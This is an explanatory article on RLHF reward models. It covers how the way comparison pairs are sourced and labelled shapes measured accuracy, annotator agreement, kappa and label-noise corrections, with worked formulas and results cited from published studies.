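# How the choice of comparison pairs shapes reward model accuracy and disagreement estimates

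## What is a comparison pair, and what is measured on it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. Developers use reward models to steer language models towards answers that people like, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF; Lambert, 2025). Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the reward model has to learn from human judgements, mostly comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A comparison pair consists of the prompt, the two responses and, usually, a label recording which response the person picked.

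In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out the general plan of learning what the user wants from feedback and then training a system to achieve it. They assumed that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce it. Comparisons fit that assumption well, but as Lambert points out, the winning answer is only better than the alternative the person saw, so both answers may be wrong.

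A label is direct evidence about one pair, and it is evidence about other responses only to the extent that the reward model generalizes. Changing the source of the responses can therefore produce a different reward model, or a different accuracy estimate for an existing one, even if the prompts, labellers and training code stay the same.

### From labelled pairs to a better policy

In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already summarize, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict which summary people had preferred. They then trained a second copy of the language model, called the policy, to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

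Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring a response depend on the difference between two rewards. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and differences of 1, 2 and 3 give 73%, 88% and 95%. Real people's choices are less regular than this, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

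To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other, they minimize

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over all training pairs. A pair that the network scores in the right order with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum before averaging. A tie adds 0.69, and a gap of 2 in the wrong order adds 2.13. The derivative matters more for the choice of pairs. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a force of 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.12 for the first of those pairs and 0.88 for the last. Once the network separates a pair widely, that pair has little left to teach it, and a dataset full of obvious contests soon stops contributing much.

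The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no predicted preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy under the training objective given below. So if an answer to a cooking question scores 3.1 and an answer to a legal question scores 2.4, the scores don't show which answer is better.

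For a fixed list of items, comparisons determine the Bradley–Terry scores, up to a shared constant, only if they link all the items together. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, extends this to language models, where scores are comparable only between responses, or features of responses, that similar training comparisons connect. If a dataset compares each of two models' answers only with other answers from the same model, it contains no direct evidence of how the two models' answers rank against each other, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

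Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well. The objective is

maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty partly to keep the policy from writing summaries too unlike those the reward model had seen in training, since the reward model scores unfamiliar summaries less reliably. The alternative is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. Lambert notes that this leaves the underlying model unchanged.

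A third method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy's own probabilities, relative to those of a reference model, can serve as the reward in the same loss. DPO still learns from comparison pairs, so where the pairs come from still matters.

### Accuracy on which pairs?

Reward models are usually tested on how often they rank a pair correctly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) call this ranking accuracy the primary metric for reward models. They say it is popular because it needs only preference labels, whereas the true reward is unavailable.

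Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it in a way that leaves no room for vagueness about the pairs. Take a prompt x and a distribution D, meaning some process that produces pairs of responses to x. Then

accuracy(r; x, D) = probability, for a pair drawn from D, that r and the true reward put the two responses in the same order

Accuracy on a set of prompts is the average over the set. It depends on D as well as r, so the claim "This reward model is 80% accurate" is incomplete unless it specifies D.

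In practice, a finite set of labelled pairs stands in for D, and the labels stand in for the true reward. Scoring conventions vary slightly, and two accuracy figures may differ for that reason alone. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count a tie as half a success. Shang and colleagues allow several losing responses for each winner and require the winner to outscore them all, which lowers the expected accuracy of random guessing from 50% with one loser to 25% with three.

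For reinforcement learning, a natural choice of D is the training prompts with responses from the current policy, since these are all the reward model scores during training. Razin, Wang and colleagues warn that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when its prompts or responses differ much from these.

### Four sources of pairs

Pairs come from four main places. Take the question of how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft, with some made-up answers:

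| Source | One response | The other response |
|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled twice | Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap. | Boil it for about six and a half minutes and put it in cold water. |
| Two different models | Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap. | Eggs are rich in protein. Boil for twelve minutes. |
| The current policy | Great question! Six minutes. Here are five tips for perfect eggs... | Great question! Seven minutes. Here are eight tips for perfect eggs... |
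| An edit | Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap. | Sixteen minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap. |

The answers in the within-model pair in the top row differ only by half a minute and some wording. Developers can widen the difference by changing how they sample, for example by raising the temperature, which makes the output more random. The answers in the cross-model pair differ in correctness, relevance and style, and any of these might be enough to identify the winner. The on-policy pair shows habits that training has produced (the compliment, the list of tips), and a dataset collected earlier may contain nothing like them. The answers in the edited pair differ in one word, and whoever made the edit knows exactly what the difference is.

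Real projects use all of these. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences, the developers drew on 17 models, had two different models answer each prompt, and required three to five annotators per sample. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the original human writers and various baselines. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, reports that annotators teaching the model to use tools chose between two messages and edited one if both had major problems. The original and corrected messages form an edited pair, whether or not anyone trains on it as such.

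These categories overlap, since every on-policy pair is also a within-model pair. In the standard procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both responses come from the model that reinforcement learning starts from, so the pairs are on-policy at the first training step and a little less so after each update. Lambert reports that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for anything from the current family of models. Two checkpoints of a single training run could reasonably count as one model or as two.

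Lambert also describes a way of building pairs that fits more than one category. A researcher asks a model for a poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with "g", asks again without that condition, and pairs the two poems under the first prompt. The same model wrote both poems, but the difference between them is deliberate, as it is in an edit. The name of a source is shorthand for how large the quality gap is, how many ways the responses differ, and how closely they resemble what the policy will write.

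### How a ranking can reverse

When a test set mixes pairs from several sources, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each source, weighted by its share of the pairs. Changing the mix can therefore reverse the ranking of two reward models. Suppose reward model A is right on 85% of cross-model pairs and 60% of within-model pairs, while reward model B is right on 80% and 66%. A has the higher overall accuracy if more than about 55% of the pairs are cross-model, and B has the higher accuracy if fewer are.

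| Share of cross-model pairs in the test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| 20% | 65.0% | 68.8% |

A scores 2.8 points higher than B on the first test and 3.8 points lower on the second. They tie when cross-model pairs make up six elevenths of the test, or about 55%. The reward models are the same in both tests, and both results are correct. Someone who plans to run best-of-N on a single policy will only compare responses from one model, so they should probably prefer B, even if a leaderboard built mostly from cross-model pairs ranks A first.

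Razin, Wang and colleagues trained five reward models on the same prompts, varying the share of prompts whose pairs came from the initial policy, a small open language model called Pythia-2.8B. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model trained only on pairs from the initial policy was right on 66.0% of test pairs from that policy and 63.0% of UltraFeedback test pairs. The one trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was right on 58.7% and 76.2%, respectively. On a test that mixed the two kinds of pairs, the UltraFeedback-trained model would score higher once UltraFeedback pairs made up more than about 36% of the total.

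In this experiment, a gold reward model, a stronger model used in place of human judgement, labelled both the training and test pairs, so noisy labels cannot explain the reversal. Pair difficulty cannot explain it either, because both reward models were tested on the same pairs. The remaining explanation is what each model had learned to rank. The reward model trained on three quarters on-policy pairs scored 65.6% on on-policy pairs and 73.2% on the others, a loss of 0.4 points and a gain of 10.2 points respectively.

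### Three things called disagreement

The word "disagreement" turns up throughout this literature with three meanings, and each depends on the pairs in its own way.

In the summarization project, labellers chose the same summary as the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Agreement rates like these reflect how close the responses were in quality as well as how careful the judges were.

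A reward model disagrees with people when it ranks a pair against the label, so its disagreement rate is 100% minus its measured accuracy. Some of this disagreement may come from label noise, the chance that a single label differs from what most qualified judges would choose. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a perfect reward model would match about 60% of individual labels if every pair in a test had a true reward gap of 0.4, and about 95% if every gap were 3.

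Reward models also disagree with each other, and their accuracy doesn't determine how often. Two reward models that are each right on 80% of pairs might never disagree, if they fail on the same pairs, or might disagree on 40% of pairs, if they never fail on the same one. When they rank a pair differently, exactly one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 20% implies an average error rate of at least 10%. A low disagreement rate doesn't imply a low error rate, because both models can be wrong on the same pairs.

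Researchers often measure this last kind as a spread of scores instead, but scores can differ even when preferences don't. One reward model might score two responses 5 and 4 while another scores them 1 and 0. Both prefer the first response by the same margin, and the scores differ only by a constant, which is arbitrary for each prompt. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found variation that constant offsets could not account for among ten reward models trained on the same data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied 25 reward models with similar accuracy on data like their training data. Two whose base models came from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first among 16 candidates more than half the time. That figure isn't comparable to a disagreement rate on pairs, because 16 candidates leave much more room to differ than two do.

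## How much do agreement rates depend on which responses are compared?

People agree more often about which response is better when one is much better than the other. The effect is large enough that the same judges, following the same instructions, can look reliable on one set of pairs and careless on another. Stiennon and colleagues measured it in 2020 on their summaries of Reddit posts. Two researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries were high-temperature samples from one policy trained with reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80% of the time when one summary was written by a human and the other was a high-temperature sample from a supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human summaries. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the researchers' margin over chance was twice as large on the second set of pairs.

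When the researchers talked the comparisons over, they agreed about 95% of the time. So discussion can settle a lot of this disagreement, perhaps because one reader noticed something the other missed. But the two readers' labels are no longer independent after a discussion, so the 95% figure doesn't measure the reliability of a single label.

The sets of pairs behind the 65% and 80% figures differ in several ways. The supplement to the summarization paper has a cleaner comparison. Both summaries in each pair come from the same model at temperature 0.7, and only the model changes between sets of pairs. The reward model has 6.7 billion parameters, and the error ranges are one standard error.

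| Model that wrote both summaries | Two labellers agree | Reward model agrees with a labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, supervised | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 |
| 6.7B, supervised | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 |
| 6.7B, trained with reinforcement learning | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |

Agreement rates are similar for the two supervised models. On the trained policy's summaries, labellers agree less with each other and with the reward model. Between the two 6.7B models, the reward model's agreement with labellers falls by 7.4 points, about three times the standard error of that difference. Agreement among labellers falls by more (10.4 points), but this is only 1.6 times its standard error because few people judged the same pairs.

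One possible explanation is that training made the policy's summaries more alike, leaving smaller differences in quality for anyone to detect. Another is that the reward model is worse at ranking the kinds of summaries it saw less often in its own training. The labellers' figures, discussed below, help to distinguish the two.

### Agreement and the quality gap

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of Llama models, annotators compared responses from two variants of the model and rated how strongly they preferred the one they chose. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, then sorted the test pairs by strength of preference.

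| Annotator's mark | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 64.6% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 57.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 52.2% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 56.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness reward model looks mediocre at 63.2% accuracy and fairly good at 80.7%. Meta's researchers noted that people also agree more often on the more distinct pairs, and argued that accuracy on those pairs matters most for improving the policy.

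The first two columns cover the same pairs, so they also show how the choice of pairs affects the measured gap between two reward models. The helpfulness model scores 16.1 points higher than the safety model on the clearest pairs, but only 2.5 points higher on the closest. A benchmark made of close pairs would wrongly make the two models look almost equally good at judging helpfulness.

The same annotator supplied both the mark and the label, so the bottom rows include pairs with similar responses and pairs whose annotator was unsure for some other reason, such as not knowing the subject.

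Language models acting as judges show the same trend. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% on pairs from models with similar win rates to nearly 100% on pairs from the models whose win rates differed most.

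A judge could achieve part of that rise without reading the answers. If people prefer one model's answers 95% of the time, a judge that always picks that model agrees with them 95% of the time.

At the other extreme, the researchers sampled two answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and showed them to three judges twice, swapping the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. All three judges are long out of date, but the test shows that when two answers differ little, an irrelevant factor, here the order of the answers, can decide the verdict.

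Pairs from two different models can still be hard to judge. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports the share of listeners who sided with the majority on three sets of synthetic speech clips: 88.7% where many clips had audible faults, 83.6% on a second dataset and 76.4% for clean clips from four commercial systems. Even 76.4% overstates agreement, because each listener's own vote counts towards the majority and the researchers used only pairs with a clear majority. If fifteen listeners flipped coins, about 60% of them would side with the majority on average. The researchers therefore split the fifteen listeners for each commercial pair into random halves and compared the two majorities. These matched only 53% of the time, against 81% for the set with many faulty clips. Each commercial system won 49% to 51% of its votes, so listeners had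 hardly any overall difference in quality to agree on.

Agreement also depends on the instructions given to annotators. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images and text, researchers rewrote their annotation guidelines and raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%. You can't tell from a low agreement rate alone whether the responses were close in quality, the instructions were vague, or both.

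### What label noise does to measured accuracy

Suppose every pair has a right answer and a single label is right with probability p, so the label noise is 1 − p. The reward model is right with probability q, which is the number we want. If their errors are independent, the reward model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Two labellers match for the same reasons, so

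agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

A reward model with q = 0.8 has a measured accuracy of 74% if labels are right 90% of the time, and 59% if they are right 65% of the time. The model ranks pairs equally well in both cases, so the 15-point difference comes entirely from the labels.

The first formula is easier to interpret after some rearranging:

measured accuracy − ½ = (2p − 1)(q − ½)

Label noise multiplies both the reward model's margin over chance and the differences between reward models by 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p = 0.9 and 0.3 when p = 0.65. Two reward models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% would score 74% and 66% with the better labels, and 59% and 56% with the worse ones. The better model still scores higher, but detecting the difference takes roughly seven times as many pairs with the worse labels. This probably partly explains why Meta's two reward models look so similar on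 close pairs. The rest of the explanation may be that close pairs are harder for the reward models themselves, which lowers their true accuracy, q, as well as p.

Under these assumptions, the highest measured accuracy a reward model can reach is p, which is higher than the agreement rate. Labellers in the summarization project agreed with each other on 72% of the pairs used to train reward models. That implies p = 83%, so a perfect reward model would match 83% of single labels.

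To work backwards from the observed figures to p and q, use

p = ½ + ½√(2 × agreement rate − 1)

q = ½ + (measured accuracy − ½) / (2p − 1)

Applied to the three sets of summaries, these give:

| Model that wrote both summaries | Measured accuracy | Implied label accuracy, p | Implied reward model accuracy, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, supervised | 70.8% | 80% | 84% |
| 6.7B, supervised | 69.7% | 82% | 81% |
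| 6.7B, trained with reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 73% | 77% |

Between the two 6.7B models, measured accuracy falls by 7.4 points while q falls by less than 4. If we take these figures at face value, noisier labels explain roughly three quarters of the fall in measured accuracy, because they would have lowered it to about 64% even if q had stayed at 81%. The change in the reward model's own ranking explains the rest.

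The data can't support that conclusion, because the labellers' agreement rate on the trained policy's summaries has a standard error of 5.9 points, about what you would expect from 70 comparisons. If the true rate is one standard error lower, at 54.5%, q is 91%, and if it is one standard error higher, at 66.3%, q is 72%. So the reward model might have ranked the trained policy's summaries more accurately than the supervised models' summaries, or much less accurately. At two standard errors below the estimate, the agreement rate is under 50% and the formula has no solution.

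The correction is this fragile because it divides by 2p − 1, which is small when labellers barely agree. It is therefore least reliable on close pairs, where it is most needed. For the trained policy, reducing this part of the error in q to 3 points would take about 450 pairs with two labels each.

### When the correction fails

The formulas assume that all pairs are equally difficult and that errors are independent. Both assumptions are false to some degree, and collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help.

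Consider a test where labels are right 95% of the time on half the pairs and 60% of the time on the other half. Two labellers agree on 71% of the pairs overall. Now take two reward models that both have a true accuracy of 77.5%:

| Reward model | Accuracy on easy pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs | Measured accuracy | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles where people struggle | 95% | 60% | 71% | 83% |
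| Equally good everywhere | 77.5% | 77.5% | 65% | 73% |

The correction overestimates the accuracy of the reward model that does worse on the pairs people find hard and underestimates the accuracy of the other, putting them 10 points apart when they are equally accurate. Real reward models are probably more like the first row, since responses close in quality are hard for both people and models to compare, so the q values for the summarization data may well be too high. Sorting pairs into bands of similar difficulty and correcting each band separately would reduce the problem, but each band would need enough repeated labels of its own.

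Dependent errors are worse. Suppose every labeller prefers the longer summary even when it is less accurate. They agree perfectly, so the formula returns p = 100%. A reward model trained on their labels will also learn to prefer longer summaries, and its measured accuracy will be excellent. The agreement figures would not reveal the mistake, so you would need judges who don't share the preference to find it.

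The summarization data allow two rough checks on whether labellers' errors are independent. In one, Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three labellers, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the 78% expected if errors are independent and labellers agree with each other 72% of the time.

The noise model fits less well in the other check, which uses pairs from the 1.3B supervised model, the set with the most repeated labels. Labellers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73.4% of the time. Under the noise model, agreement between a labeller and a researcher should fall between those rates, at about 71%, but it was 77.7%. Unequal difficulty can't explain this, because for given rates within each group it can only lower the rate between groups. Chance may explain some of the gap (the researchers'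 figure has a standard error of 4.1 points), and so may differences in which pairs each group judged.

Another approach is to get trusted labels for a small sample and measure the noisy judge's errors directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) did this for win rates on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. It treated the human votes as the truth, used 10% of them to calibrate an AI judge, and corrected the judge's verdicts on the rest. The uncorrected verdicts could rank the models in the wrong order, and the correction improved the ranking. A judge can change the order if it makes more mistakes about some models than about others, whereas uniform noise wouldn't.

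### What kappa corrects

Many papers report Cohen's kappa instead of a raw agreement rate. Kappa measures how far two judges exceed the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each judge uses each label. If one label dominates, two judges will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this, so it can be low even when agreement is high. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero. This happened because their labels hardly varied, not because the annotators did anything wrong.

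*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) contains a milder case. AI judges checked whether legal answers followed from the documents supplied and labeled 86% of them "fully supported". Two judges assigning labels at random in that proportion would agree about three quarters of the time, which lowers kappa. The modest kappa on the labels did little harm to the preference pairs built from them. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from other judges' labels, 91.7% kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed.

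For preference labels, kappa usually adds less information than it appears to. If the two responses appear in random order and the judges pick left or right, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. The three labeller agreement rates in the summarization data become 0.37, 0.42 and 0.21. Under the noise model, kappa equals (2p − 1)², so it falls on harder pairs just as the raw rate does. The labellers may have scored 0.21 on the trained policy's summaries because those pairs were closer, so this score doesn't show that they were half as careful as when they scored 0.42.

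Kappa also depends on how you record the same judgements. Suppose two judges each prefer the stronger model's answer 90% of the time, and they agree on 90% of the pairs. Recording which model won gives a chance agreement of 82% and a kappa of 0.44, while recording which side of the screen won gives a chance agreement of 50% and a kappa of 0.80.

Kappa doesn't remove the effect of dropping ties either. In the MT-Bench study, people agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them, which correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.62. Kappa adjusts for the higher chance agreement without ties, but not for the remaining pairs being easier.

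### Disagreement that isn't noise

Under the noise model, there is a right answer and a dissenting label is a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting disagreements where every vote was a tie or a slight preference. Kappa, weighted to penalize large disagreements more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. These figures don't cleanly compare the datasets' difficulty, because MultiPref annotators compared the responses directly while HelpSteer2 annotators scored each one separately.

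The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed, allowing more than one cause per pair.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt was a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other had 53. Someone who likes short answers will consistently choose the shorter one, so that choice is not label noise.

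Developers often train reward models on the majority vote, which gives a 3–2 split the same label as a 5–0 vote. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores and measured the difference between the scores it gave the two responses in each pair. The average difference was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. Where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, it was 1.34, closer to the average for an agreed winner than for a tie.

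Asking people to repeat a comparison is one way to tell differences in taste from noise. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Each pair had one response that drew on the person's stored memories and one that didn't. People preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of the comparisons. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called that response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

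With so few comparisons, the difference between strong and slight preferences is only about 1.4 standard errors. Overall, people changed their own earlier answers about a third of the time, even though the researchers had picked pairs whose responses differed substantially. If that is typical, a good part of what looks like disagreement between people is each person's own inconsistency. In response, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences, so its accuracy of 72.8% applies to clear cases.

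Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that some labels reflect no preference. They draw on survey research, where people often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between two prompts that meant the same thing.

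In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Such errors lean in one direction, so they don't average out over enough labels as random errors would, and a noise model with a single p can't represent them.

Some researchers might reply that a better noise model, such as one with separate parameters for each annotator, could account for the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but answer that an absent preference and a preference that shifts with wording need different treatment, because only the second carries any information about values. They also consider inattention, and point out that the inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks.

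Their evidence is less direct for comparison pairs than for ratings. A person who gives a reply 50 one day and 100 another may have changed how they use the scale, and side-by-side comparison removes that problem. The researchers think people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Unstable preferences are therefore most concerning for close pairs and questions about values, which is another reason to doubt that a single p can describe a mixed dataset.

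### Should training pairs be ones that people agree on?

If labels on close pairs are so unreliable, leaving those pairs out of training seems sensible. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested this on the summarization data, using pairs that more than one person had judged. Agreement varied widely between pairs. For one pair of summaries about a road trip, 22 people split 11–11, while for another pair, about dating a married man, all 22 chose the same summary.

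They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest agreement, a set balanced across agreement levels, and a random selection. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The balanced set produced the most accurate model, and the lowest-agreement set produced clearly the worst.

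This fits how the training loss works, since obvious pairs soon contribute little to it. Pairs near an even split have nearly random labels, which push the reward model in inconsistent directions. A set of pairs with a range of agreement rates includes some that are hard enough to be informative but clear enough to have meaningful labels.

The four reward models also learned different things. Gooding and Mansoor compared their scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order. For the most accurate version of each model, the results were:

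| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The balanced set did best on coherence and relevance, but did much worse than the highest-agreement set on factual consistency. Someone who mainly wants a policy that doesn't make things up might reasonably choose the reward model trained on the highest-agreement set, despite its lower overall accuracy. The random set has no serious weakness here, and it takes no effort to select.

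The conclusion rests on one dataset. The researchers acknowledge that the balanced and random sets had similar spreads of agreement, so the study is better evidence against using only the clearest pairs than for any particular mixture. The test pairs were also a random sample, so they resembled the balanced and random training sets more than the other two. A test made only of clear pairs might have favoured the highest-agreement set. The balanced set also led to the best policy as measured by ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. However, ROUGE scores matched a labeller's choice only 58% of the time on the 1.3B model's pairs.

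Stiennon and colleagues found something similar with the full dataset. Low-confidence labels helped less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out, and removing the labellers who agreed least with others didn't help. This supports the result but isn't independent evidence, because the summaries and labellers are the same.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports a contrasting result on other data. Carefully verified preferences improved accuracy on every benchmark tested, while reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposing preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. The developers suspected that clean training data improves benchmark scores because the benchmark pairs themselves have a strong preference signal. If so, this result also depends on which pairs are in the test.

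Differences in how the two projects filtered their data help reconcile the two findings. Skywork's developers removed conflicting labels, whereas Gooding and Mansoor selected pairs by agreement, which depends on both the quality gap and the reliability of the label. Their lowest-agreement pairs were close in quality and also had poor labels. Neither project isolates the value of close pairs with good labels, which are expensive to get. If single labels are right 60% of the time, a majority vote needs 17 people to be right 80% of the time. A useful experiment would fix the quality gap and vary the number of labels per pair, with the same total labelling budget for every training set.

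## What do pairs drawn from one model by different sampling teach a reward model?

A developer who samples both responses from the same model can still control how much they differ. One way is to change the temperature. Another is to sample N responses, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others at random (best against random) or with the worst (best against worst). With N = 2, both rules give an ordinary comparison of two random samples.

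For now, we assume that the judge never errs and no two responses tie. We rank each response by its percentile among everything the model might write to that prompt, so a response at the 90th percentile beats 90% of the alternatives. The figures below then follow from probability alone and hold for any model and prompt.

| How the pair is built | Winner's average percentile | Loser's average percentile | Both below the median | Both above the median |
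|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random samples | 67 | 33 | 25% | 25% |
| Best against random, N = 4 | 80 | 40 | 6% | 35% |
| Best against random, N = 16 | 94 | 47 | 0.002% | 47% |
| Best against worst, N = 4 | 80 | 20 | 6% | 6% |
| Best against worst, N = 16 | 94 | 6 | 0.002% | 0.002% |

Pairing the best of N responses with a random one widens the average gap only modestly, from 33 percentile points to at most 50, however large N is. It changes coverage more, because comparisons between two poor responses nearly vanish. Pairing the best with the worst widens the gap to 88 points at N = 16, but comparisons between two good responses vanish as well.

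However, percentiles only rank a model's answers to a question, so if the model answers almost the same way every time, its 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile answers may be about equally good. Temperature matters because it changes how much quality varies between percentiles.

### Temperature and hard negatives

Training a search engine on hard negatives, which are wrong results that closely resemble right ones, helps it. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, tested whether the same holds for language models. They trained the maths model Mathstral-7B with three rounds of DPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The winning response was always correct. They used four kinds of losing response, listed here from easiest to hardest to tell from a correct one: an answer to an unrelated prompt, an answer to a different maths problem, a wrong answer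 sampled at temperature 1, and a wrong answer sampled at temperature 0.7. The final model did better when the losing responses were harder to tell from correct ones.

These labels were reliable because maths answers can be checked. The result is some evidence that close pairs are valuable when their labels are right, an effect that the filtering studies on human labels could not isolate. However, it comes from a policy trained directly on pairs, not from a separate reward model.

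On open-ended prompts, where a reward model supplied the labels, lowering the temperature helped only up to a point. For Gemma2-2b, a small chat model, policies improved as the temperature fell to about 0.9. Below that, the preferred and rejected responses became indistinguishable and training got worse. For Mistral-7B, the turning point was about 1. In other runs, Jin and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt and trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. The best temperature for Mistral-7B was then 0.8, the lowest they tried. Taking extremes from a larger batch may restore some of the contrast lost at low temperatures, but the training objective also differed between the two sets of runs.

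### The reward that best-of-N pairs imply

In the table above, N changes which pairs the reward model sees. It also changes the scores that the reward model learns, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out. They assume a perfect judge. For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a random response from the model is no better than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it is strictly worse. Then y is the best of N if all N samples are no better than y, but not all of them are strictly worse:

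P(y is the best of N) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

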